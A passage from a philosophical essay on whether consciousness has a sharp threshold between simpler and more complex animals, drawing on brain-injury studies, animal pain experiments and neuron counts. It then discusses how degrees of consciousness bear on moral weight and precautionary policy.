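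Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set this cut-off in 2016 using recordings from 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. The unconscious recordings came from people who reported no experience after deep sleep or anaesthesia with drugs such as propofol. The conscious recordings came from people who were awake, dreaming, or under ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive but later able to describe vivid dreams. The researchers looked for the value that best separated the two groups and found that 0.31 did so without error.

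This result is impressive as a test of the index, especially because the index classified the unresponsive ketamine group correctly. But it isn't evidence of a sharp threshold, because a cut-off drawn from clear cases can't show whether there are unclear ones. If we counted the hairs of 75 men who were definitely bald and 75 who definitely weren't, some number would separate the groups perfectly, but baldness would still be vague.

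The unclear cases are patients with severe brain damage. People in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. People in a minimally conscious state show small, inconsistent signs, such as following an object with their eyes. In early work on the index, vegetative patients scored between 0.19 and 0.31 and minimally conscious patients between 0.32 and 0.49, which looks like a sharp boundary.

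The cut-off separated patients less cleanly in larger samples. When Casarotto and colleagues applied it to 81 patients, 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious scored above it, but so did 9 of the 43 in a vegetative state. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found a similar pattern in a new group, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones scored above the cut-off. The unresponsive patients who scored above it may be conscious but unable to show it, or the index may be wrong about them, and we can't find out by asking them.

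Simulations also suggest that the groups overlap. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* calculated a related measure from computer models of people's brains. The average was 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones. Values typically differed from their group's average by more than 20 points, so a single value is weak evidence of which group a brain belongs to.

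Smaller injuries can leave people unsure what to report. In blindsight, a person with damage to the visual cortex seems blind in part of the visual field but can still guess correctly what is there. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* describes a patient who had to label each answer "seen" or "guessed". She did better than chance even when she said she was guessing. When she used the four-point awareness scale instead, she beat chance only when she reported at least some experience. The two-option question had apparently led her to report very faint vision as guessing, which is a reason to be careful with any method that allows only two answers.

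### From one brain to a series of species

All these experiments compare different states of people who are, or recently were, conscious, whereas the continuity argument compares different creatures. A sudden jump in one kind of comparison doesn't imply a jump in the other. A mousetrap snaps shut in a fraction of a second, but a series of traps could have weaker and weaker springs until the last one barely moves. Similarly, ignition might be abrupt in every animal with a workspace, yet become weaker and less widespread along a series of simpler brains.

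A gradual change in human awareness wouldn't rule out a sharp line between species either. The faintest glimpse a person can report comes from a brain with billions of neurons, and it may be far richer than the first experience in the series, if there was one.

Experience also differs from access, which is the availability of information for report and decision. If Lamme is right that local feedback is enough for a visual experience, a person might start to see a word well before 270 milliseconds. The jump would then mark when the person became able to report an experience that had already begun. Sergent's recordings without a task show that the late activity doesn't depend on giving a report, but they can't rule out earlier experience.

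*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* sets out experiments on monkeys and mice, which can show whether brains unlike ours have similar jumps. But mice have a cortex and complex behaviour, so a sharp threshold for consciousness, if there is one, could lie among much simpler animals.

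## Do animal nervous systems form a continuum?

People share ancestors with the simplest animals alive today, so evolution has produced a series much like the one from doorbell to person. The principle behind this series, which Ginsburg and Jablonka give in *How Did Consciousness Evolve?*, is that all living things descend, with modifications, from one ancestor or very few. We can imagine a single line of parents and children that starts with a small worm-like animal living before the Cambrian period began, about 540 million years ago, and ends with a woman alive today.

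Suppose the line has 300 million generations, and nervous systems grow along it from 300 neurons to 86 billion. The average growth per generation is then less than a hundred-thousandth of 1%, which is far smaller than the ordinary differences between siblings. The ancestor-chain argument uses this similarity:

1. The worm-like ancestor was definitely not conscious, and the woman definitely is.
2. Every child on the line had almost the same nervous system as its parent.
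3. Such a small difference can't separate a definitely unconscious parent from a definitely conscious child.
4. So some animals on the line were borderline cases.

The third step applies the continuity argument's disputed premise to parents and offspring. The chain guarantees that the series exists, but it doesn't prove the premise. Every animal in the chain functioned well enough to reproduce, whereas a half-built machine between a doorbell and a robot might not work at all.

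Gradual evolution is also compatible with a sharp start. In *Consciousness and Evolution*, McGinn holds that consciousness arose step by step, after a mutation slightly changed some animal's brain and led to the "first glimmers". But a glimmer is already an experience, so if McGinn is right, there could have been a first conscious animal whose parent felt nothing, with rich experience developing slowly afterwards.

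Parents and children can also differ more than their brains suggest. Bob Fischer, a philosopher writing in the magazine Asterisk, describes fruit flies to which a team in Korea gave the human receptor for capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. Ordinary flies lack this receptor and readily drink liquid that contains capsaicin. The altered flies took a sip, ran away and rubbed their mouthparts, and eventually starved rather than drink more. A single gene made the difference, but only because the flies already had everything else they needed to detect harm and flee from it. Someone who believes in a sharp threshold could say that one mutation completed consciousness in the same way, but they would then have to explain what was missing beforehand and why it couldn't have been partly present.

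The chain of ancestors supports fewer conclusions about living species, because most of the intermediate animals are extinct. Every living species could be either clearly conscious or clearly not, even if many of its ancestors were borderline cases. Similarly, Italians and Romanians today can't easily understand one another, even though both languages developed from Latin without parents and children ever speaking different languages. A wide gap between two living species is therefore not evidence that evolution made a sudden jump.

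### Counting neurons

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, puts the nervous system of the nematode worm *C. elegans* at about 300 neurons. The exact figure for the usual form of the worm is 302. The other numbers here are common estimates:

| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a nematode worm | 302 |
| *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish | hundreds to a few thousand |
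| Fruit fly | about 140,000 |
| Honeybee | about 1 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million |
| Human | about 86 billion |

The figures for the worm and *Hydra* cover the whole nervous system, while the others cover only the brain. Many other species fall between these species, so there is no obvious break in the numbers.

But the number of neurons is a poor guide to what a nervous system can do. Fischer notes that brain size depends largely on body size, because a larger body takes more neurons to map. And billions of neurons can make little difference to consciousness, as Tononi's example of the cerebellum showed.

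Whether *Hydra* or the nematode ranks higher depends on whether we compare how many neurons they have or how those neurons are organised. *Hydra* usually has more neurons, but they form four separate nets, each with its own job. The worm's smaller nervous system includes circuits that correct for the effects of its own movement. When a worm turns its head, the smell it detects may change even though nothing around it has changed, and the worm has to distinguish this from a change in its surroundings. Godfrey-Smith says that nobody has yet found circuits dedicated to this in jellyfish or their relatives, including *Hydra*.

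### Godfrey-Smith's gradual history

Godfrey-Smith argues that experience probably evolved gradually, because sensing, nervous systems and behaviour did. If experience had appeared suddenly while the biology changed smoothly, the two would seem to be separate things, as dualists believe. He allows that the biology might have included an abrupt change, but he prefers to see first whether a gradual history makes sense.

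He begins with human experience. Someone drives along a familiar road while planning the next day. On some theories, the road drops out of the driver's experience completely. Godfrey-Smith thinks that the road still contributes to it, as do the seat, hunger, mood and tiredness, because being that driver would feel different without them. He calls the whole combination an experiential profile. In the history he explores, animals had simple profiles of this kind long before they had human-style attention or could report anything:

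- **Single cells** sense their surroundings and respond in ways that help them survive.
- **Nerve nets** allowed early animals to coordinate the parts of a larger body.
- **Animals with a left and a right side** developed more unified nervous systems, which could track what the animal itself was doing.
- **Cambrian predators and prey** relied more on vision and other senses that detect distant things. Patterns of activity across the whole brain, which had originally organised movement, could now combine information from several senses.

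Godfrey-Smith argues that saying consciousness comes in degrees doesn't make bacteria slightly conscious, just as saying height comes in degrees doesn't make any more people tall. He also rejects a single scale from less to more conscious. Biological complexity comes in degrees too, but organisms can be complex in many different ways, so there is no second most complex organism.

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that a creature either has a point of view or doesn't, just as a country either is or isn't a member of the United Nations. Godfrey-Smith replies that a point of view can become more or less definite, and that consciousness may vary along several dimensions. Variation along several dimensions doesn't answer the objection by itself, since animals that differ in degree could all be definitely conscious. He needs the claim that having a point of view is itself a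 matter of degree.

He also has to explain why the Cambrian arrangement would involve any experience. He says he finds it hard to consider it without thinking of something like an experiencing being, but he admits that such intuitions don't count for much. He also mentions another possible history, in which many complex animals are rather disunified and the ability to bring everything together came late. His stated aim is to make space for a gradual view, and his account does that without showing that evolution took this path.

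### Three proposed transitions

Some researchers look for a particular ability or structure that marks the beginning of consciousness. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can learn the value of a new combination of features, such as a blue triangle that smells of mint, even if none of the features predicts anything on its own. It can also connect a signal with a later outcome and build on what it has already learned. According to Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, they hold that this ability reliably predicts a cluster of traits that together indicate consciousness.

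The word "unlimited" suggests a sharp difference from ordinary learning, but there are many possibilities in between. If an animal can detect 20 features, the number of signals it can learn about depends on how many features it can combine:

| Most features in one signal | Possible signals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

The totals rise steeply, but an animal could be anywhere on this scale. For example, it could learn pairs reliably and triples only occasionally. Mikhalevich raises a different objection, to Ginsburg and Jablonka's claim that the arrival of consciousness was one of the major transitions in evolution, a technical category that includes the joining of single cells into bodies. Mikhalevich argues that the arrival of consciousness doesn't fit this category, however important it may be to people.

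Colin Klein and Andrew Barron argued in 2016 that insects have experiences because parts of their brains do the same job as the vertebrate midbrain. They built on Bjorn Merker's theory that experience consists of an integrated simulation of an animal's body in its surroundings. They thought that nematodes and jellyfish lack such a simulation. However, the simulation has no obvious minimum, since it could include one sense or five and cover the next centimetre or a whole meadow.

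Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, reject the midbrain theory. They argue that human feeling depends on the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and cite soldiers who lost feeling after shrapnel damaged it. They don't claim that every animal needs a cortex, but they use it to work out what kind of processing feeling requires. Their argument goes like this:

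1. An animal feels a stimulus only if its brain is aware of its own processing of that stimulus.
2. This awareness depends on a hierarchy of forward models, which are circuits that predict the brain's own sensory processing.
3. These models need particular connections between neurons.
4. The fruit fly's brain lacks the connections needed to model its response to harmful stimuli.
5. So fruit flies, and other insects with similar brains, can't feel pain.

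This is the sharpest of the three proposals, since a second level of prediction is either there or not. But tiny networks could meet this condition too, unless the predictions must also be good enough, which is a matter of degree. The first two steps are also controversial. Key and colleagues say their model may be deficient and knowledge of insect brains may be incomplete. Fischer notes that a newer map of the fruit fly's brain shows much more integration than scientists expected, although integration isn't the same as hierarchical prediction.

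Klein and Barron count the fruit fly as conscious, but Key and colleagues don't. If there were one obvious gap between the nervous systems of living animals, the two groups would probably agree on where it was.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) draws lines to guide precautions when the evidence is uncertain. He classes adult insects, octopuses and crabs as "sentience candidates", but puts insect larvae, spiders, snails and nematodes in a lower category for animals that need more investigation. A caterpillar and the butterfly it turns into are therefore in different categories. The boundary between them reflects the available evidence and doesn't imply that experience begins at a particular moment inside the chrysalis.

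### Bees, hermit crabs and ants

Experiments on pain could show whether simpler animals have some of the capacities that people have. Researchers often test whether an animal will accept harm to get something it wants, because a reward presumably wouldn't affect a simple reflex.

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, offered each bee two pairs of feeders, marked by different colours. The first pair always contained a 40% sugar solution. The second contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The researchers initially left all the feeders at room temperature, then heated the first pair to 55°C. When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating reduced the first pair's share of the feeding from 50% to 30%. The bees used the hot feeders more when the alternatives were less sweet.

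A fixed rule could produce the same pattern. Suppose a bee gives each feeder a score, heat always subtracts one point, and a logistic curve converts the difference in scores into the share of visits. If the sweeter feeder starts three points ahead, heating it reduces its share from 95% to 88%. If the two feeders start level, heating one reduces its share from 50% to 27%. Heat seems to matter less when the reward is better, but the penalty is one point in both cases. To show that bees weigh heat flexibly, the researchers needed to find an interaction, meaning that the penalty changes with the sugar on offer.

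Gibbons and colleagues reported an interaction, but Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda disputed it. Read and Nityananda's own analysis of the data didn't support the original conclusions, according to *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Bee-ing Human's summary of their critique.

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues defended their bee result in 2026 in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*. They point out that the critics' model assumes that heat affects every bee equally. Their own model allows the effect to vary between bees, and it fits the data much better. It gives a P value of 0.033, the probability of an interaction at least this strong if there were really none. The value is 0.037 if they include nine bees that they had left out, and 0.041 if they remove one bee that had strongly affected the critics' results.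 In a separate test, the feeders contained only unheated water, and the bees' choices resembled their earlier ones, which suggests that they were using memory.

Read and Nityananda remain unconvinced in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception* (2026). Gibbons and colleagues seem right that bees could differ in how they respond to heat. But even in their own analysis, all three P values are only slightly below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the evidence for flexible weighing is modest.

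The results for hermit crabs are clearer. These crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless they have another to move into. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, describes an experiment in which crabs received increasingly strong shocks until they left their shells. On average, they left a preferred type of shell at 17.7 volts and a less preferred type at 15.0 volts. In another experiment, 95% of the crabs left their shells when the water had no added odour, but only 41% did when it smelled of a predator. Shocks also made crabs more ready to move into a new shell a day later. Elwood argues that a reflex wouldn't depend on the quality of the shell or have such lasting effects. He considers the results consistent with pain but not proof of it.

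In the newest experiment, reported in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) divided 300 ants into three equal groups. They cut off the end of one leg in the first group, burned the same part in the second, and only handled it in the third. They then placed the ants on a plate and heated it in steps. Four days after treatment, the uninjured ants began to walk much faster at 38°C, while the ants with a missing leg tip did so at 36°C. People with nerve damage can similarly find gentle warmth painful, a condition called allodynia.

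The burned ants didn't fit the pattern, because they sped up only at 40°C. Vorjans and colleagues think the burns had damaged the ants' ability to walk. Thirty of the burned ants had died by the fourth day. Injury also made ants react more strongly to temperatures that were already unpleasant, but only in some tests. The increased sensitivity after amputation is the most convincing result, and it resembles earlier findings in fruit flies, where increased sensitivity follows the death of neurons that normally inhibit the escape response.

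In all these experiments, behaviour varied by degrees within a species. A hermit crab, for example, tolerates more shock in some shells than in others. But people also accept more or less pain depending on the reward, and they are conscious throughout. These gradients therefore don't show that consciousness varies by degrees between species.

### Headless frogs and a single synapse

Sceptics doubt that such behaviour is evidence of experience. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, propose ruling out any supposed sign of feeling that also occurs where feeling is presumably absent. They look at plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without a functioning cerebrum, and people who are unaware of a stimulus. Responses found among these cases include withdrawal from harm, apparent emotion, and reactions that change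 with hunger or painkillers. If Mason and Lavery are right, none of these responses is good evidence that an insect feels anything.

The disagreement is old. Key and colleagues recount that when Eduard Pflüger pulled the paw of a headless frog in 1853, the frog hid it under its belly. Pflüger concluded that pain must arise below the head. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz concluded instead that we cannot infer from an animal's response to a stimulus whether it has an experience.

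Trade-offs may be no better as evidence. The nematode appears to weigh its hunger against the risk of drying out. Once researchers knew the circuit, the neurobiologist Björn Brembs says, the apparent decision came down to a single inhibitory synapse, a connection through which one neuron makes another less active. He gives a similar account of fruit flies that keep courting despite danger. Dopamine builds up during courtship and increasingly suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so the fly needn't compare the danger with the reward.

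Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, take such criticisms seriously and use them to improve the tests. The worm's circuit is simple to describe, but that doesn't show that the worm feels nothing. McDermott made this point about leeches, and Fischer adds that scientists may one day explain human behaviour without mentioning pain, which wouldn't show that people can't suffer.

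Even so, the worm's synapse matters for the continuity argument because a simple trade-off, like feedback, can begin when a circuit gains one connection. A threshold at trade-offs would therefore be fairly exact, but it would lie below a worm with 302 neurons. A threshold above the worm would require trade-offs that are flexible enough or draw on enough memory, and flexibility and memory both come in degrees.

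### Whether the signs arrive together

A gap between conscious and unconscious animals might still be visible if many abilities appeared together. Fischer explains the facilitation hypothesis, the idea that consciousness makes a cluster of abilities easier. One is trace conditioning, which is learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time. Another is quickly learning that a signal that used to be safe is now dangerous. People seem to manage these tasks only when they are aware of the connection, so these abilities are better candidates for signs of consciousness than withdrawal or grooming. Finding that some species had all of them and the rest had none would be good evidence of a real division, while finding different ones in different species would favour a patchwork.

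The results so far don't settle which of these is true. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* reports that flies and cockroaches meet six of eight criteria for pain, more than some animals that UK law already recognises as sentient. Bees and their relatives met only four until Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, tested whether bees tend an injury. In the two minutes after a 65°C probe touched an antenna, bees groomed that antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds when the probe was unheated. Over 25 minutes, the two groups did not clearly differ.

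That experiment raised the bees' score to five, although nothing about bees had changed. A low score may mean that nobody has done the right test, or that the test suits some animals better than others. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* discusses a study in which injured honeybees didn't take more morphine than uninjured ones. Insects lack the receptors that detect morphine, so this result isn't good evidence that bees don't feel pain.

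Even one criterion can give mixed results within a species. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes prawns that rubbed an antenna after researchers treated it with acid or pinched it. A local anaesthetic reduced the rubbing after acid but not after a pinch.

The existing experiments therefore show neither a smooth gradient across species nor a cluster of traits that arrive together. To find either, researchers would have to give the same tests to many species, including nematodes and jellyfish, and adapt each test to what the animal can sense and do.

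## Degrees of consciousness and how much a being counts

The continuity argument supports only the conclusion that no exact line separates conscious animals from the rest, so some systems are borderline cases. It doesn't show that very simple animals are conscious to a small degree, or that they matter morally to a small degree. A nematode might have no consciousness at all, even if there are borderline cases somewhere between nematodes and people. Anyone who thinks the worm has a small amount must also argue that consciousness comes in degrees.

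### What "more conscious" could mean

Experiences vary by degree in many ways. A toothache can be mild or severe, and seeing the view from a mountain involves more detail than seeing a blank wall. But a person with a severe toothache isn't obviously more conscious than a person with a mild one, just as a loud radio isn't more switched on than a quiet one.

Andrew Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023) analyses when a property that varies by degrees counts as degrees of consciousness. Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, but that most theories imply it does. Integrated information theory is the clearest example, because it treats phi as the amount of consciousness. Workspace theory is harder to apply. If one brain broadcasts a sound to 900 processes and another broadcasts it to 600, the first brain can do more with the sound,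 but a critic could deny that the first brain is more conscious of the sound.

The blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* defends the opposite view, that talk of partial phenomenal consciousness makes no sense. It accepts that a patient can be barely awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, and that someone can only just make out a shape in the mist. But it treats these as degrees of wakefulness and clarity, since it is still definitely like something to be half awake.

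Lee and Mankowitz reply that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimum-standard adjective, like "bent." A rod with the slightest bend is bent, but another rod can be more bent. If "conscious" works the same way, a being with a very low degree of consciousness is conscious, not a borderline case, and there is definitely someone there who might be suffering.

### Profiles instead of levels

Doctors often place patients on a scale that runs from coma to full wakefulness. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen objected to such scales, and the main worry is that a single scale leaves out important differences. Someone in a vivid dream may be experiencing far more than a brain-injured patient who is awake but can only follow an object with their eyes. But the patient is the one who responds to the world, so it isn't clear which of them should rank higher.

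Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, extend this objection to other species. They think the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus barely makes sense, and they propose describing each species by a profile with five dimensions:

- **Perceptual richness** is the amount of detail an animal consciously perceives with a given sense. Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than people do, but less detailed visual ones.
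- **Evaluative richness** is how finely an animal's good and bad feelings vary. Rats will put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh taste against temperature.
- **Unity** is the extent to which an animal's experiences belong to a single point of view.
- **Temporality** is the extent to which experiences join up over time, both from moment to moment and through memory and planning. California scrub-jays plan ahead when they store food.
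- **Selfhood** is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. Chimpanzees and magpies have reportedly used a mirror to find a mark on their own bodies. So has a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, although that result is disputed.

One species ranks above another overall only if it is higher on every dimension. If the five dimensions varied independently, only one pair of species in 16 could be ranked this way. Birch and his co-authors say that some dimensions, such as temporality and selfhood, may be correlated, which would make clear rankings more common. But two species can be impossible to rank even on perceptual richness alone, as the comparison between elephants and people shows.

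The profiles describe how an animal is conscious if it is conscious at all, so they don't show where consciousness begins. But they raise a problem for counting minds. Birds have no corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain. When pigeons learn to respond to something in the upper or side part of one eye's view, nearly all of them fail to respond when the other eye sees it there. Birch and colleagues ask whether every bird could be a pair of conscious subjects, and whether an octopus could be two or even nine, but they say current evidence doesn't settle this. If birds were pairs, a farm with 10,000 chickens would have 20,000 subjects.

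### How good or bad a life can be

An animal that sees more colours than a person doesn't necessarily matter more, because the extra colours may not make its life better or worse. In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, Dung (2023) therefore asks which parts of a profile affect wellbeing, meaning what is good or bad for the animal itself. Dung defines an animal's capacity for wellbeing as the range between the best and worst its life can be. If a mouse's wellbeing could vary between −10 and 10 and a person's between −50 and 50, the person would have five times the capacity. Some researchers have argued that elephants can develop post-traumatic stress disorder. If other species can't, an elephant's worst possible state may be worse than theirs.

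A large capacity matters only if the animal uses it. Dung points out that people ultimately care about how often and how far an animal departs from a neutral state. An animal that could suffer terribly but almost never does would concern us less than its capacity suggests.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to quantify such differences. In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, a team member explains that its "moral weights" estimate how intense an animal's good and bad feelings can be compared with a human's, assuming that only such feelings matter to wellbeing. The main result was that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain.

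### Counting neurons to measure moral weight

A simpler method is to weight animals by the number of neurons they have. On the usual estimates, one person would count as much as about 1,200 mice, 86,000 honeybees or 285 million nematodes. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver lists several advantages: neurons can be counted in principle, their number correlates to some extent with abilities that might matter morally, and using them is clearly better than ignoring animals altogether.

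*Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, a summary of the research, finds no straightforward evidence or compelling conceptual argument that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. It recommends combining neuron counts with other measures instead of relying on them alone or dismissing them.

How much an elephant counts depends on which neurons we include. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, so on the simple method it would count for about as much as three people. But nearly all of these neurons are in the cerebellum, which seems to contribute little to consciousness. If we include only the cerebral cortex, the elephant has about 5.6 billion neurons to a person's 16 billion, and would count for about a third of a person. To choose between these answers, we would need to know which neurons matter for wellbeing,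 but the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

There is also no obvious reason why pain should be more intense in a larger brain. A fire alarm in a cottage can be as loud as one in a hotel. A larger brain may represent more about an injury, such as its exact location and likely consequences, without making it hurt more.

### Three rules for deciding who counts

Suppose a government has to decide how to treat crabs, snails and nematodes. It could adopt one of these rules:

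- Protect only beings that are definitely conscious.
- Give each being a weight that depends on its degree of consciousness, or on how closely it resembles a clearly conscious being.
- Take proportionate precautions wherever there is a realistic possibility of suffering.

A rule that protects only definitely conscious beings can miss some of them, because a being can be definitely conscious without anyone else knowing it. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening it had been to have her airway suctioned, and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. A hospital that protected only patients known to be conscious would not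 have protected her. The rule also gives borderline cases no protection, even if they are almost identical to beings that receive full protection.

Weighting avoids that abrupt difference. It fits with Tomasik's view that everything resembles a conscious mind to some degree, but it requires numbers that nobody knows how to obtain.

Birch's own framework relies on precautions. He uses "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people identify risks and design precautions. Sentience needn't be likely, but it isn't enough that nobody can rule it out, because at present that standard would exclude nothing.

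Anyone whose decisions could make a sentience candidate suffer then has a duty to consider what precautions would be proportionate. A cook who doubts that crabs feel anything should still think about stunning a crab before boiling it. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, ideally with at least 150 members, to judge what is proportionate, because experts often build their own values into their advice without noticing. A panel may decide to do nothing. If evidence made dust mites sentience candidates, for example, there might still be no reasonable way to help them.

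This framework works whether or not consciousness has a sharp threshold, because it draws its lines based on evidence. For example, Birch classes human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, but says this line may move as new evidence emerges. The phrase "realistic possibility" also has borderline cases, but these are less of a problem than an arbitrary threshold in nature, since people can decide where to set a standard of evidence, as examiners decide on a pass mark.

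The framework doesn't entirely avoid the question of weights. A panel considering whether to ban an insecticide has to compare a risk to billions of insects with a cost to farmers. The panel can't call a ban proportionate without at least a rough idea of how much an insect's suffering would matter.

### Ten billion worms and five people

Very small weights matter when they apply to enough beings. A hectare of farmland can easily contain 10 billion nematodes. Suppose that a farmer's pesticide would make each of them suffer for an hour, and that without it, five people would suffer from hunger for an hour. If each worm's hour counts for a billionth as much as a person's, the worms' suffering equals that of 10 people, so the farmer should let the five people go hungry. With weights based on neuron counts, it would equal that of about 35 people.

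Choosing a smaller weight only moves the problem to a larger area. By a common estimate, the world's soils contain about 4 × 10^20 nematodes:

| Weight of one nematode | Total for one hectare | Total for the world's soils |
|---|---|---|
| one billionth of a person | 10 people | 400 billion people |
| one trillionth | 0.01 people | 400 million people |
| one quadrillionth | 0.00001 people | 400,000 people |

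A natural response is to set a cut-off below which a being's weight is zero. If beings just above the cut-off have a substantial weight, a tiny difference between two nervous systems makes a large difference to how much each being counts. The weight could instead rise gradually from zero at the cut-off, just as income tax applies only to earnings above an allowance, so that someone who earns a pound over the allowance pays only pennies. But then beings just above the cut-off have tiny weights, and the problem returns if there are enough of them for those weights to add up to a large total. In either case, anyone who proposes a cut-off has to explain why it belongs in one place and not another.

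Another response is to deny that weights add up in the ordinary way. Suppose a group of *N* nematodes counts for *N*/(*N* + 10 billion) of a person. The 10 billion worms in the field then count for half a person, and no number of worms can outweigh one person. The drawback is that whether it is wrong to hurt the worms in one field would depend on how many worms are suffering elsewhere. If 4 × 10^20 worms are already suffering, making another 10 billion suffer adds almost nothing to the total.

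Denying that weights add up also leads to a new version of the sorites argument:

1. Arrange beings in a series from a person to a nematode, each slightly simpler than the one before.
2. An hour of suffering for a thousand beings of one kind is worse than an hour of equally severe suffering for one being of the kind just before it in the series.
3. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
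4. So an hour of suffering for enough nematodes is worse than an hour of suffering for one person.

Anyone who thinks that no number of nematodes could outweigh a person has to reject one of these claims. The second is the obvious one to reject, but then it seems that at some point in the series, no number of slightly simpler beings can outweigh one being of the kind before. This is as hard to believe as a sharp threshold for consciousness. A defender of the view could say that it is indefinite where the second claim fails, just as it is indefinite which added hair ends baldness. The second claim would also fail if the worms at the end of the series can't suffer at all.

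The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. People are bad at imagining large numbers, so their reluctance to let worms outweigh a person may not be good evidence against it. A farmer who accepts it may still not know whether to spray, because nobody knows whether spraying causes nematodes more suffering than it prevents. But the conclusion is much harder to accept if weights never reach zero. The observable universe contains about 10^80 particles. If each counted for 10^−60 of a person, together they would count for 10^20 people, and an action's effects on particles would matter far more than its effects on humans.

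This result comes from the assumption that everything has a weight above zero, not from continuity, since a gradual scale can reach zero. This seems a good enough answer for particles. It helps less with nematodes and insects, because nobody knows whether they are simple enough to have a weight of zero.

### A chance of suffering and a borderline case

People also use numbers below 1 to express uncertainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that crabs are conscious, and that boiling a crab without stunning it does 100 units of harm if it is conscious and none if it isn't. The expected harm is 20% of 100, or 20 units. If stunning prevents that harm and costs the equivalent of 10 units of harm, it is worth doing.

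This calculation makes sense because there is a fact that the cook doesn't know. Without a test for consciousness, the cook's best option is to stun every time, at a loss of 10 units. With a perfect test, the cook would stun only in the 20% of cases in which the test was positive, for an average loss of 2 units. The test would therefore be worth up to 8 units.

Now suppose that scientists know everything about a snail's nervous system and that the snail is a borderline case of consciousness. A test would reveal nothing more. If 1,000 unresponsive patients each have an independent 20% chance of being conscious, about 200 of them probably are. But 1,000 borderline snails don't divide into some that feel something and others that feel nothing. Someone who dislikes gambling with other beings' suffering therefore has a reason to be especially careful with the patients that doesn't apply to the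 snails, since harming the snails isn't a gamble.

Giving a borderline case half weight is hard to justify, as Mogensen's example of Joe shows. Joe's neurons are gradually replaced by chips. In the simplified version with 200 acceptable definitions of "brain", Joe has a vivid experience under 100 of them when 500 natural neurons remain, which suggests a weight of 0.5. If speakers also accepted definitions that required up to 800 natural neurons, there would be 400 definitions, and the weight would fall to 0.25. But how people use the word "brain" seems irrelevant to how much Joe's pain matters.

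One alternative is that it is indefinite how much the snail counts, with acceptable answers ranging from nothing to the full weight of a conscious snail. Another is to decide directly how much its capacities matter. A weight of 0.5 might then be chosen as a moral judgement, not as the chance that the snail is conscious. Birch notes that some materialists expect "sentience" to turn out to refer vaguely to several different processes, such as attention, global broadcasting and self-monitoring. He says they will eventually have to decide which of these should take over the moral role that sentience has now.

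Both problems can arise together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that snails are definitely conscious, a 30% chance that they definitely aren't, and a 40% chance that they are borderline. If a borderline snail counts *w* times as much as a conscious one, a snail's expected weight is 0.3 + 0.4*w*. That could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and we couldn't learn what *w* should be by experimenting on snails.

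Epistemicists would treat the borderline snail as another case of ignorance, because they think there is a hidden fact about whether "conscious" applies to it. They could therefore multiply the moral weight it would have if conscious by the probability that it is conscious. But if the word's hidden boundary depends only on how people use the word, it is unclear why the snail's moral weight should depend so much on which side it falls.

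### Levy's case for functional capacities

These problems would matter less if moral status (counting morally for one's own sake) didn't depend mainly on experience. Levy (2024) argues in *Consciousness Ain't All That* that moral status may depend largely on functional capacities, meaning what a mind can do.

Levy begins with the view, held by some philosophers, that every conscious being is irreplaceable and that nobody may trade its welfare for someone else's. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so on this view it would seem wrong to set traps around a grain store, even if only a few mice would die and many people needed the grain. Levy thinks factory farming is unacceptable, but he also thinks people may put human lives before those of mice when they have to choose.

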